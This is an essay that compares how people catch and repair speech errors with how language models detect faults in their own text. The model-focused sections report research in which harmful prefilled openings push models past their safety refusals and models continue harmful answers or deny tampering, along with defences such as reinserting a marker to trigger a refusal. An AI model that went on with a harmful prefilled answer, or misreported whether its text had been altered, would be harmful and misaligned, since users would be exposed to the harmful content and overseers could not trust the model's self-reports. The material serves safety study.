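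Lind and colleagues conclude that people learn what they have said partly by listening. In the companion paper *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) contrast this view with theories in which speakers know what they said by comparing it with their intention. An inner loop should have found nothing wrong with "grey", yet participants went by the "green" they heard. The researchers suggest that either the inner loop does not operate while people speak aloud or hearing can override it. The 42 corrections also show the outer loop working properly on false feedback, since participants compared the word they heard with the colour they had seen, found a real mismatch and repaired an error they had not made.

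The low detection rate depends on how one counts. Once a participant had noticed an exchange, the researchers left out that person's later exchanges, because the participant was now on the alert. This removed 129 of 284 usable exchanges and limited each person to one detection, so the 64 detections came from 64 of the 78 participants. If every omitted exchange counted as detected, the rate would be 68%. Gauvin and Hartsuiker cite a recount that puts it at about 73%, and they add that the demanding colour task may have made exchanges harder to notice. They do not consider the experiment conclusive evidence against the perceptual loop.

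The two Swedish words also sound alike, and both were plausible answers. Lind and colleagues acknowledge that someone naming a picture of a cat would probably distrust the word "mat". They expect people to accept inserted words in ordinary conversation too, where there is often no single right thing to say, but they did not test this.

Even so, these speakers accepted a false record of their own words, although they could still feel their mouths move and remember the colour on the screen. Llama had less evidence to check against when Silver and colleagues altered its solutions, because it had no other record of what it had originally written.

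## How long speakers take to stop and to repair

Psycholinguists time a repair in two parts. The error-to-cutoff time runs from the start of the error to when the speaker stops, and the cutoff-to-repair time runs from then to the start of the correction. When Levelt's speaker said "Go from left again to, uh..., from pink again to blue", the first interval covered "left again to" and the second covered "uh" and the pauses around it. Levelt measured the delay by counting the syllables between the faulty word and the cutoff, three in this example. Later researchers measured both intervals in milliseconds.

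Hearing is too slow to explain a repair like "v- horizontal". Suppose the speaker stops 140 milliseconds after starting to say "vertical", which is about when Gauvin and Hartsuiker report that early cutoffs are most common. In *Error Monitoring in Speech Production*, Hartsuiker and Kolk (2001) built a computer model of Levelt's theory, which required estimating how long each step takes. Nooteboom and Quené (2019) list these estimates in *Temporal aspects of self-monitoring for speech errors*. They give the following timetable for a speaker who relies on hearing.

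| Step | Duration | Time since the word began |
|---|---|---|
| Hear the sound | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| Recognise what it is | 100 ms | 150 ms |
| Compare it with the intended word | 50 ms | 200 ms |
| Stop speaking | 150 ms | 350 ms |

A speaker who had to hear the error before stopping would stop 350 milliseconds into the word, much too late to have said only "v-". Stopping alone takes 150 milliseconds, so someone who falls silent 140 milliseconds into the word must have begun to stop about 10 milliseconds before it started. These durations are only estimates, but hearing would have to work two and a half times as fast to explain this cutoff. Cutoff times also have a second peak, about 500 milliseconds after the first. Speakers have enough time to hear the error before these later cutoffs, but they make them just as often when noise drowns out their voices.

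### Levelt's main interruption rule

Levelt proposed a rule for when speakers stop: "Stop the flow of speech immediately upon detecting the occasion of repair." By "immediately" he meant after a constant lag of about 200 milliseconds or less. If the rule is right, speakers should stop wherever they are, even in the middle of a phrase or word.

Levelt found that in 71% of error repairs, speakers stopped inside the reparandum or directly after it. One speaker who had given a wrong direction said "Straight on to no-", breaking off inside the word "node" even though that word was correct. Of the 172 cutoffs inside a word, 67 left a fragment that could not be a word in Dutch.

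However, speakers did stop at the ends of phrases more often than chance would predict. When they had talked on for at least a syllable after the faulty word, 66% of their cutoffs fell at the end of a constituent, a phrase such as "to the yellow dot", compared with 58% for comparable places in their other sentences. They may have noticed the trouble and then finished the phrase, which would break the rule, or they may notice trouble more often at the ends of phrases. To test this, Levelt looked at speakers who had stopped directly after the faulty word and so had not talked on to finish a phrase. Their cutoffs fell at the end of a phrase in 74% of cases, so he concluded that speakers detect trouble more often there. Similarly, a language model that starts to correct itself only at the end of a sentence may have detected the fault there, or may have detected it earlier and finished the sentence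 anyway.

Levelt then tested this explanation on colour names. He checked every colour name in the 2,809 descriptions against the patterns and found 218 errors that speakers had corrected and 254 they had not, a detection rate of 46%. The rate was about 15% for some colour words early in a phrase and 57% for those at the end. The lower figure is less certain because only 143 of the 472 errors were in earlier positions. Levelt suggested that speakers need their attention to plan the message at the start of a phrase and have more left to check their words towards the end.

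As an exception to the rule, speakers tend to finish a word that is not itself wrong, whether it is neutral or unsuitable. They broke off inside a word in 26% of cutoffs at the faulty word, but in only 13% of later cutoffs, when the word they were saying was usually fine.

When speakers finished a wrong word before stopping, Levelt assumed they had not yet noticed the error, so he did not count these cases as exceptions to his rule that speakers stop as soon as they notice one. This assumption makes the rule hard to refute, since nobody can observe when a speaker notices an error. Brédart found that speakers interrupted long wrong words more often than short ones, which fits the assumption. But a long word also gives a speaker more time to prepare a replacement, so the same result would appear if speakers waited to stop until they had one ready.

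### Planning a correction while still talking

If speakers started planning a correction only after they stopped, every correction would follow a noticeable pause. Hartsuiker and Kolk estimate that restarting the plan takes 50 milliseconds, working out the sounds takes 110 milliseconds per syllable, and selecting and launching the movements takes 200 milliseconds. A one-syllable correction would therefore begin about 360 milliseconds after the speaker stopped.

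In *Theories of monitoring and the timing of repairs in spontaneous speech*, Blackmer and Mitton (1991) published the first such timings, from 1,525 repairs by 61 callers to a radio talk show. Nakatani and Hirschberg (1994) cite a rate of one disfluency every 4.6 seconds for these callers. Many corrections began sooner after the cutoff than any existing model predicted. Blackmer and Mitton concluded that people can plan corrections while they are still talking, and that Levelt's rule does not fit the timings.

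The short gaps are evidence against the assumption that speakers halt all planning at the cutoff and only then begin a new plan. They do not show that speakers delay the cutoff, because speakers could begin stopping as soon as they notice an error and start planning the correction at the same moment.

In Hartsuiker and Kolk's model, when the monitor detects an error, one process stops the speech while another plans the repair. With their average durations, speech stops after 150 milliseconds and a one-syllable correction is ready after 360, so the gap is 210 milliseconds. It would be 360 if planning began only after speech stopped. Both durations vary, and if stopping is slow enough or planning is quick enough, the correction is ready before the speaker falls silent and there is no gap.

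Hartsuiker and Kolk compared their model's output with the error-to-cutoff and cutoff-to-repair intervals measured in an earlier experiment by Oomen and Postma. The full model reproduced both intervals, and also how they shorten when people speak faster. When Hartsuiker and Kolk removed the inner loop, so that the model could detect errors only by hearing them, its error-to-cutoff times became much longer than the measured ones.

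The simulation shows that an inner loop through the comprehension system would be fast enough, but not that speakers use one, because another kind of inner monitor could produce the same timings if it were equally quick. The model also underestimates one interval. It predicts that speakers stop about 200 milliseconds later when they detect an error by hearing it than when they detect it internally, but the measured difference is about 500 milliseconds.

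Nooteboom and Quené tested several of the model's predictions with tongue twisters. In two experiments, 57 Dutch speakers read sequences of four words, such as "water rapper roeper wallen", as fast as they could. They said each sequence three times from a screen and three times from memory. The researchers measured about 1,160 repaired consonant errors. The average times in the two experiments for sequences of two-syllable words were as follows.

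| Interval | Error at the start of a word | Error in the middle of a word |
|---|---|---|
| Error to cutoff | 179 and 181 ms | 160 and 164 ms |
| Cutoff to repair | 133 and 153 ms | 189 and 207 ms |

Individual times varied widely around these averages. Error-to-cutoff times ran from close to 0 to about 1,000 milliseconds, and cutoff-to-repair times ran from 0 to more than 1,000. Cutoff-to-repair times of exactly 0 were more common than the rest of the distribution would predict. In the second experiment, speakers went straight into the correction after about 8% of errors at the start of a word and 2% of errors in the middle. Nooteboom and Quené take these cases as evidence that the correction was available before the speaker stopped. In some cases it may have been ready well before the cutoff, but a recording cannot show how long before.

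Speakers repaired fewer errors in the middle of a word than at its start, and took longer to produce the correction. Nooteboom and Quené think that speakers check a planned word from beginning to end and pay less attention to its later sounds, which are easier to predict. Speakers also repaired a smaller share of errors in the fourth word of a sequence than in the first, though this trend was not statistically reliable. Levelt had found the opposite pattern within phrases. The difference is at least consistent with his explanation, because a tongue twister has no message to plan and so speakers have no reason to find checking easier towards the end.

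The same timings suggest that covert repairs of sound errors are rare. If speakers often detected an error early enough to stop before saying anything, recordings would contain only the slower part of the distribution, and the curve of error-to-cutoff times would break off abruptly at 0. Instead, the curve peaks between 100 and 200 milliseconds and has almost tailed off by 0, so few cases seem to be missing. Speakers usually detected these errors before saying them but could not stop in time.

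This finding is hard to reconcile with the experiment on taboo slips, in which speakers seemed to suppress obscene phrases before saying them. Nooteboom and Quené allow that an entirely different process might remove errors silently. They also limit their conclusion to errors of sound, and leave open the possibility that speakers covertly repair wrong or unsuitable words much more often. Levelt's 236 covert repairs came from people describing patterns, who had more to reconsider than the sound of a word.

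Nooteboom and Quené found almost no covert repairs, so they also could not test one of the model's predictions. In the model, people plan words faster than they pronounce them, so the later words of an utterance wait longer to be spoken. This leaves more time to check them, so covert repairs should become more frequent towards the end of the utterance.

### Where the replacement comes from

Theories differ on how a speaker produces a correction that starts 0 milliseconds after the cutoff. In Levelt's theory, the speaker builds it again from the intended message. Nooteboom and Quené propose that the speaker often has it already, because the correct word was competing with the error all along. Someone who means to say "good beer" but starts to say "bood geer" has both "good" and "bood" active. "Bood" is more active at first, but "good" remains active and can replace it when the speaker stops.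 If "good" has faded by then, reactivating it takes longer.

*Testing a theory of repairing segmental speech errors* looked for signs of this in a new analysis of two experiments with 230 speakers in all. Both used the taboo study's technique of priming people to exchange the first sounds of two words. Priming makes the correct words and one particular slip more active and suppresses other candidates. A primed slip should therefore involve two main competitors, while other errors may involve several.

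Speakers stopped much sooner after primed slips (188 milliseconds on average) than after other errors (467 milliseconds). Nooteboom and Quené treated cutoffs earlier than 432 milliseconds as signs of internal detection. By this criterion, speakers detected 86% of the repaired primed slips internally, but only 36% of the other repaired errors. Corrections also followed the cutoff sooner after primed slips. Among internally detected errors, 15% of corrections to primed slips came without a gap, compared with 5% for other errors, but there were too few cases for this difference to be reliable.

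Most theories would predict some of this, because the "other" errors included responses with several mistakes, which are harder to sort out. A more specific prediction is that if the replacement is a competitor that gradually fades, repairs should be slower and more often wrong when speakers detect the error late. Nooteboom and Quené had found in an earlier analysis that the time from cutoff to repair was about 200 milliseconds longer after late detection, and in this one the correct word was less dominant among late repairs. Speakers who rebuilt the word from the message would have no obvious reason to be slower just because they started later. Still, errors that take long to detect may also be harder to correct for other reasons.

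Burgess and Nozari (2022), in *A conflict-based model of speech error repairs in humans*, turned a similar idea into what they describe as the first computational model of speech error repair. It extends the conflict theory, in which a small gap between the two most active words signals a probable error. The model goes through the following steps to name a picture of a cat:

1. The picture activates "cat" and, more weakly, related words such as "dog". Random noise disturbs both.
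2. At time step 20, the model produces whichever word is most active.
3. The picture continues to feed activation into the network for five more steps.
4. At step 25, the model checks which word is now most active. If it is a different one, that word replaces the first.

Suppose noise has pushed "dog" just ahead of "cat" at step 20. The picture supports "cat" more strongly, so "cat" will probably overtake "dog" by step 25. The model then corrects itself without restarting or using a separate record of which word was right.

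In 50,000 simulated trials, this procedure corrected 76% of errors but also replaced 1.8% of correct words with wrong ones. The model gets only about 2% of words wrong, so 10,000 words would contain about 200 errors and 9,800 correct words. The procedure would fix about 152 of those errors but introduce about 176 new ones, leaving slightly more errors than before.

Burgess and Nozari therefore let the model make a replacement only when conflict at step 20 was high. They measured conflict with this formula, where a₁ and a₂ are the activations of the two words:

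conflict = ln(1 / |a₁ − a₂|)

With the threshold set at 4.25, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.014 between the activations, the model corrected 62% of errors and spoiled 0.7% of correct words. The researchers consider this a reasonable match for people, who correct about 50–65% of their errors in collections of natural speech. Over the same 10,000 words, however, the model would still spoil about 69 correct words while correcting 124 errors. It seems to need a better way to leave correct words alone.

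The basic version also failed to reproduce a known result. In an earlier experiment, people described cartoons with sentences such as "The yellow curtain jumped over the brown window". They made more errors on the second object than on the first but corrected a larger share of them. The model corrected 62% of its errors on the first object and 59% on the second. Burgess and Nozari then added a feedback loop, which tracks the average conflict for each position in the sentence and strengthens the input from the picture where conflict is usually high. The loop produced the right pattern, but they had searched for settings that would fit the result, so they have not yet shown that it can predict a new result.

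The model covers only repairs that replace one word with another. It has no separate process for stopping, and its time steps do not correspond to milliseconds, so it cannot explain why speakers stop when they do. Competition between words is also less likely to produce some other repairs. A speaker who abandons a sentence and starts afresh needs a new plan, not just an alternative to one word in the old plan.

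### Stopping early or waiting for a replacement

Speakers who notice an error can stop at once and pause while they prepare the correction, or keep talking until it is ready. Seyfeddinipur, Kita and Indefrey (2008), in *How speakers interrupt themselves in managing problems in speaking*, describe this as a choice between accuracy and fluency. They classified 448 repairs as major, such as a fresh start, or minor, such as a corrected sound, and measured the gap before each repair. A major repair should take longer to plan than a minor one, so speakers who always stop at once should leave a longer gap before it. The researchers concluded that speakers stop when they are ready to produce the repair, not when they detect the problem, and so prefer fluency.

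In *Monitoring speech production and comprehension*, bilinguals were slower than native speakers to name pictures in their second language, but not slower at monitoring speech. The researchers suggest that people plan the stop and the repair at the same time, and that bilinguals stop later in their second language because the repair is harder to prepare. Nooteboom and Quené also cite experiments by Tydgat and colleagues in which speakers could stop very quickly but did not always do so.

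In the tongue twisters, though, more than nine in ten corrections came after a measurable gap, and some gaps lasted over a second. If speakers always waited to stop until the correction was ready, nearly every gap would be close to zero. Nooteboom and Quené infer that speakers can postpone stopping only for a limited time, probably not much more than 500 milliseconds for errors they have detected internally, and then stop even if no correction is ready. Tongue twisters may be unusual in this respect, since people reciting word lists have little reason to keep a listener's attention.

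The timings therefore show that speakers can plan a correction while still talking, so the strict version of Levelt's rule, in which planning starts at the cutoff, is wrong. It is unclear from the timings how often speakers deliberately delay the cutoff, because someone who stops 400 milliseconds into an error may have noticed it late, or noticed it early and kept talking. Experimenters can narrow this down by changing a picture while someone is naming it, because they then know the earliest moment the speaker could have noticed a problem.

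The 500-millisecond delay is short, about three syllables at the speed of the tongue twisters. It does a listener little harm when the error is a wrong colour. It would do more harm with an insult, because three syllables may be enough to finish the word.

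## What a language model can detect in its own output

People detect many of their speech errors before they hear them, so a speaker can break off "vertical" after "v-". There are three places where a language model could detect a fault.

| Where the model could detect the fault | What it would check | Closest match in speech |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity before it emits a token | The token it is about to choose | Inner loop |
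| Hidden reasoning before the answer | Text it has written that the user may never see | Outer loop, although to the user a correction here looks like a covert repair |
| The answer so far | Text the user can already read | Outer loop |

An inner loop is hard to demonstrate because a model computes every token from the whole prefix. If its internal activity changes just before it writes "wait", it may be reacting to an error already in the text. Under the internality condition in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a model's report about its internal state counts as introspection only if the model could not have inferred it from its own earlier output. By the same standard, evidence for an inner loop has to show that a model detects a fault without reading the faulty words.

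A model may also retain a trace of what it planned to write, because the internal activity it computed for earlier tokens stays available during generation. It could compare an emitted word with that trace, much as the speaker in Levelt's outer loop hears "dog" and compares it with the intended message. A model could therefore have access to its plans and still detect errors only after making them.

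### Restarting under steering

Llama 3.3 70B drifted from probability to body positions and then restarted. McKenzie and colleagues tested whether it restarted because it detected the interference with its internal activity or, more simply, because it detected that the text it had already written was off topic.

The researchers steered the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable topics. They chose a feature unrelated to the question and added it to the activity at every token, so the steering continued during any attempt to recover. They set the steering strength so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 on average. A second model split each answer into attempts wherever the text explicitly started again, and scored each one.

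Llama restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. In about half of these cases, or 3.8% of all answers, the new attempt was better than the first. Four smaller models from the Llama and Gemma families stayed below 1%, but the researchers cannot tell whether size, design or training explains the difference. Steering with directions taken from random Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate, 3.6% of 278 answers, so the result does not depend on the autoencoder.

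These figures exclude answers that returned to the topic unannounced. The researchers tried a judge that looked for gradual recovery, but dropped it because it scored such answers much higher than a human rater did. Explicit recoveries were often incomplete. The second attempt at the probability question scored 75, up from 0 for the first, but it still brought in Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

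McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers that had gone off topic and gave them to the same model as the start of its own answer. They then let the model continue without steering, to separate the effect of steering from the effect of the text it had produced.

| Condition | Answers with a restart | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic opening, no steering | 7.0–13.5%, depending on length | about 95% |
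| Steering throughout, same questions | 2–3% | about 50% |

The model can therefore restart just from reading the off-topic text, without detecting the steering itself. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in restart rates, because it used only questions on which the steered model had written a long off-topic passage, which excluded those where it had recovered early. The unsteered rates are only somewhat higher than the overall rate of 7.4%. The difference in success rates is larger, although the 95% figure is based on only about 70 restarts. Steering most likely causes this difference by continuing to disrupt the answer after the model has noticed the problem.

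This is an outer loop, and it is not very sensitive. Even without steering, and after up to 2,000 characters of irrelevant text, the model continued without an explicit restart at least 86% of the time.

The model's reading of its own output explains less of what happens after the restart. Once the model has written a few words on the right topic, those words should help keep it there. McKenzie and colleagues measured this effect in 447 episodes by scoring what the steered model wrote next. The continuation scored 8.7 with no opening and 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic opening, while the model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. On-topic context accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction, which names the mistake, or from some internal process that the restart sets off. The comparison may also favor the model's own text, because the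 study defined these episodes as ones in which the correction had worked.

The researchers also looked for internal features that contribute to restarts. They compared the model's activity on questions paired with matching answers and with shuffled answers, and found 26 features that differed. Setting these to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers and successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features with similar levels of activity did not reduce either rate.

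The 26 features therefore contribute to restarting, but most restarts happened without them. Only about half of the features were more active on mismatched answers, and some seem to respond to document formatting. Removing all 26 features reduced successful restarts from 12 to 9 on 20 new questions, with about 240 answers per condition, but these counts are too small to support a firm conclusion.

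The features were 4.4 times as active during off-topic passages as in answers that needed no correction. In the example the researchers plotted, the features' activity began to change before the restart appeared. The model could already read the off-topic words in the prefix, so this early change may not indicate an inner loop.

### More attempts without better corrections

McKenzie and colleagues added an instruction to stop and return to the question if the model noticed itself going off topic. The model restarted in 31.7% of answers, up from 7.4%, and restarted successfully in 14.8%, up from 3.8%. About half of the restarts succeeded with or without the instruction. The instruction may have made the model check its text more often, or it may only have made phrases like "wait" more likely.

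Training had a similar effect. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write answers that began on the wrong subject, admitted the mistake and then answered properly. One started to explain how to add fractions, switched to Roman aqueducts and then returned to fractions. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of normal and self-correcting answers, with the latter making up between 10% and 90%. The training ignored the off-topic part of each example so that the model would learn to recover without learning to digress.

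The steered model restarted more often when the training mixture contained more self-correcting examples, but the proportion of restarts that improved the answer did not change. The model may have learned to produce the form of a repair without getting better at repairing. Alternatively, the steering itself may have limited how good any second attempt could be. This second explanation is plausible because the 70B model's corrections succeeded far more often once the steering was off. The training examples also contained no steering, so the model never practised correcting itself under test conditions. McKenzie and colleagues note that the result comes from one training recipe on one model, and it does not rule out improving corrections through training.

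### A judgement the model does not make unprompted

A model may miss a fault in its output even when it can recognise that kind of fault. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found a large gap between models' ability to recognise harmful answers and their use of that ability. Their method uses the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a short sequence of special tokens that the program places between the user's message and the model's answer. Safety training teaches models to refuse directly after this marker. They found that inserting it again partway through an answer makes the model reassess the request with its partial answer in context.

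The basic version works as follows:

1. At regular intervals, for instance every 100 tokens, the program makes a temporary copy of the conversation so far.
2. It adds the marker to the end of the copy.
3. The model continues the copy for up to 20 tokens.
4. If the continuation contains a refusal, the program stops the real answer and shows the refusal. Otherwise it deletes the copy and the answer continues.

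A faster version skips the continuation and passes the model's internal activity at the marker to a simple classifier, which compares a weighted sum of that activity with a threshold. The researchers trained this classifier on harmful and harmless conversations, sampling each answer every 25 tokens.

In the tests, the models' answers began with harmful text from a GPT model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. An opening of only 25 tokens reduced refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in many models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token opening, but more than 95% of the time after 500 tokens once the program reinserted the marker. The table below shows the results for Gemma 2 9B with a 500-token opening. The last column gives false alarms on harmless requests that contain alarming words, or ordinary refusals for the model with no added check.

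| Check | Harmful answers stopped, across four test sets | Harmless requests refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
| Reinserted marker | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Reinserted marker with classifier | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

A model that will continue a harmful answer will usually reject the same text if a marker prompts it to judge that text. The marker adds no information about the request, so the prefix already contained everything needed to detect the harm.

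It is less clear whether the model had already judged the answer before the marker. The classifier separated harmful from harmless answers much better at the marker than at the answer's last token. As answers grew longer, the separation improved at the marker and worsened at the last token. The model may therefore judge the answer only when the marker prompts it to. If so, it has an unused ability to judge its answers and is not overruling a judgement it has already made.

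Some models, however, did not act on the signal even when it was present. In a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, the classifier detected nearly all the harmful answers, but reinserting the marker was less effective at producing a refusal. After the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 on harmful answers, the classifier still detected about 90% of them. Models that do arithmetic can likewise contain internal signs of an error and still continue from it. Researchers can extract such information with a classifier even if the model does not use it.

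In Any-Depth Alignment, an outside program schedules the checks and stops the generation, so the method is not mid-generation self-correction. Some harmful tokens can reach the user between checks. The version that relies on a refusal also misses harmful answers that don't trigger one.

### Disowning words placed in an answer

Experiments with steering and reinserted markers don't show whether a model has any record of what it meant to write. To test this, Lindsey had a model read a sentence and give the first word that came to mind, but replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude Opus 4.1 usually said the word was an accident.

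The model could have reached this verdict by reading the text, since "bread" had nothing to do with the sentence. Lindsey therefore repeated the test, but added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activity while it processed the sentence, before the forced word. Opus 4.1 then accepted the word as intended more often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding a different word's pattern did not have the same effect, and neither did adding the forced word's pattern after that word, during the follow-up question.

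The visible text was the same each time, so the verdict must have depended partly on earlier internal activity. Opus 4.1 relied on false evidence of what it had been about to output, unlike the people who accepted a substituted word in the speech-exchange experiment, whose false evidence was of what they had already said. The planted pattern may have worked less directly, by making the sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" looked like a natural response. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence correctly, but that doesn't rule out a subtler change in how the model represented the sentence's meaning.

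In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found a similar effect in an open model, Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, then started its answer with "Haggis is". After the model finished the answer, they asked it whether someone else had supplied the opening. For five subjects, including food and sport, the probability it gave to "prefilled" ranged from 0.56 to 0.99.

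The researchers then replaced the stored activity for the user's request with activity from a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 for four of the five subjects and to 0.16 for the fifth. The reverse swap made the model disown openings it had generated itself. This evidence shares a weakness with the bread experiment, because the swap changed the model's record of the request along with any plan for the answer. The model may have been checking its answer against what the user seemed to have asked for.

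The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the full answer, just before the verdict. The model therefore seems to compare its answer with the stored activity only when someone asks about the answer. A check made that late can produce an accurate report but cannot interrupt an answer in progress.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that the model continuously represents how surprising the latest token was, given its own previous prediction. When the researchers increased this signal, the model became less certain about the next token. The mechanism resembles the one in forward-model theories of speech, and it could register a wrong digit that the program had drawn by chance. But it responds only after the token has appeared, and its measured effect is to increase uncertainty, not to stop generation. It would also tend to miss a harmful passage in which each token follows naturally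 from the last, just as a conflict-based monitor misses a confident error.

Models' judgments about harmful answers also seem to depend less on any memory of intention. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) forced harmful openings on ten open models, then asked them Lindsey's question. Where the opening had changed whether the model refused, the models still described an average of 25.3% of the answers as intended. Even Qwen3 14B, which best distinguished forced from natural answers, described 12.7% as intended.

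When the models disowned an answer, they mostly cited safety or their rules on refusal. After Nguyen and colleagues removed the direction in the models' internal activity most closely tied to refusing, the models claimed forced answers as their own almost as often as natural ones. Removing random directions often weakened the distinction too, so refusal may not be the whole explanation. Still, the models often seem to disown an answer because they read it and recognise it as something they should not have written.

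The reports also depended on how the question was worded. When asked whether anyone had tampered with their answers, three of the Qwen models nearly always said no, even when someone had. Fine-tuning could make models more accurate on the original question, but the improvement did not carry over to the question about tampering. Most of the trained models also became more likely to continue from a harmful opening, so a model that reports a bad answer more accurately afterwards is not necessarily more likely to stop it.

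### Errors planted in reasoning

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, compared how models recover from text planted in their reasoning and from text planted in their answers. They chose harmless questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as between independent and big-budget video games, and inserted text arguing for the other option.

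When the text was inserted as reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 48.6% of cases. When asked afterwards, it identified the inserted text as foreign in about 35% of cases, and it never mistook its own text for foreign text. In 25% of cases it returned to its preference without identifying the insertion, and in 11% it identified the insertion but had followed it anyway.

Text inserted at the start of the answer was harder to resist. Opus 4.5 followed the insertion and only later identified it in 28% of those cases, and it returned to its preference without identifying the insertion in only 12%. Models may therefore recover more easily during reasoning, perhaps because text in that form leaves the conclusion open. But the evidence is indirect, because the researchers could not insert text into Opus 4.5's hidden reasoning and had to imitate reasoning inside the visible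 answer.

Wang and colleagues also found that detection and recovery depended on different cues. Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models more likely to identify it but had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. Recovery depended much more on whether the text contradicted the model's preference. So a model can return to its usual answer simply because that answer remains likely, with no sign that it has detected an error. When the researchers replaced earlier answers in ordinary conversations and only asked the models to continue, the models almost never remarked on the change.

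### Noticing a concept before writing it

Another of Lindsey's experiments provides the best candidate for an inner loop. Lindsey told Claude models that researchers might plant a "thought" in their internal activity and asked whether they noticed one. At the most effective setting, Opus 4.1 reported the planted concept and named it correctly about 20% of the time. It had to report the detection before writing the word, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own text. In 100 trials without a planted concept, it never reported one.

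Some detections came too late to count as successes. In one, Opus 4.1 denied noticing anything, began to describe its state as typical, wrote "amphitheaters" and then added "wait, that's odd". This is outer-loop monitoring of a single misplaced word, and it looks more like a spoken repair than the successful cases do.

Attempts to repeat the experiment on other models have had mixed results. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reproduced the detection in large open models, but the models often could not identify the concept and guessed common ones such as "apple". This resembles Nozari's smoke detector. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also reports detection without false alarms, and traces the ability to training done after the initial training on text. But *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes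 in 400 trials. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) shows that training can produce the behaviour in a much smaller model, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that correctly named concepts absent from its training.

*Introspection or entropy?* offers a more basic criticism. Its author found that planting concepts in 14 open models also moved their answers towards "yes" on unrelated questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. On average, answers to the question about planted thoughts shifted no more than answers to the unrelated questions. The shift was also about the same whether the question named the planted concept or a different one. The author concludes that planting a concept mostly makes a model less sure of its usual answer, which here is "no".

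Lindsey tested for a general bias towards "yes" and found none, but counted the models' answers, not the scores behind them. Suppose "no" leads "yes" by 10 points on an obvious question and by 1 point on an uncertain one. If planting a concept shifts the gap 2 points towards "yes" on both questions, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.03% on the obvious question and from 27% to 73% on the uncertain one. Counting answers would reveal a change only on the uncertain question.

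A researcher who worked on *Latent Introspection* replied that the critic had left the planted concept active while the models answered, which could itself push them towards certain words. *Latent Introspection* planted the concept in an earlier part of the conversation and removed it before the model replied. The model usually denied noticing anything, although its middle layers carried a clear signal that faded in the last few layers. When the prompt accurately explained how such introspection could work, sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A general loss of confidence does not easily explain that result. The criticism also does not apply to the bread experiment, since the critic accepts that some models use earlier internal activity to decide whether a word was theirs.

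The abilities also seem to be separate. In Opus 4.1, the layer where planted concepts most affected whether the model disowned words was earlier than the layer that worked best for reporting thoughts. Removing directions tied to refusal improved the detection of planted concepts by about 50% in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, but in Nguyen and colleagues' study it almost erased the difference between how often models claimed natural and forced answers. Models may have several narrow checks, as Nozari proposes for speakers, and evidence that a model has one is only weak evidence that it has the others.

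These experiments make it likely that some models can sometimes detect unusual internal activity before it affects their text. An inner loop would need this ability, but the experiments tested whether models could detect a planted concept, not an error in the next word, and the models had been asked to look for it. None of them cancelled a faulty token. To demonstrate an inner loop, researchers would need to find a signal that the next token is wrong, block that signal, and show that the model then makes more errors of that kind. Until someone does this, the best explanation for the restarts and refusals that models produce partway through an answer is their ability to read what they have already written.

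## At what point in an answer a model can stop

A model that detects a fault by reading its own text could in principle change course at the next token. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, took longer when it answered a disguised harmful request. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines that answer. Haiku named the subject, began to give harmful information, finished the sentence and then refused, starting with "However". The researchers wanted to know why it didn't refuse sooner.

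The researchers used attribution graphs, diagrams of the internal features that contributed to a given token. To draw them, they built a substitute for Haiku that replaces hard-to-interpret components with 30 million features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. The substitute copies Haiku imperfectly, so they treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in Haiku itself.

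### From the first word to the refusal

Haiku wrote the name of the subject before it had internally represented the word's meaning, so at that stage it had no basis for refusing.

Once the word was in the text, it was part of Haiku's input, but the features linked to harmful requests and refusals stayed weak. The two most plausible candidates for these features reached about 30% and 10% of the activity they showed on an undisguised version of the request. Haiku produced the next few words mostly through copying and grammar. The researchers suspected that it had represented the subject and the request for instructions but had not yet combined them.

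To test this, they turned on a feature for the combination at the word that named the subject, at ten times the strength it reached later in the answer. Haiku could then refuse immediately. Features for the subject alone raised the probability of refusal from almost nothing to only 6%, and didn't make refusal the most likely outcome at any strength.

Haiku combined the two facts without help when it began its answer by restating the request. The features for the combination then reached about 80% of their level on the undisguised request. Refusing now competed with finishing the explanation, and the chance of refusal changed within a few words:

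- Just after the restatement, Haiku had about a 5% chance of starting a refusal.
- Slightly later, about 30% of its continuations avoided the request, for instance by ending the sentence with a statement that it would not give specifics.
- After the next word, which supplied a specific detail, refusal became very unlikely. The researchers checked every plausible alternative token at each later position, and Haiku nearly always went on giving details until it reached the end of the sentence or clause.

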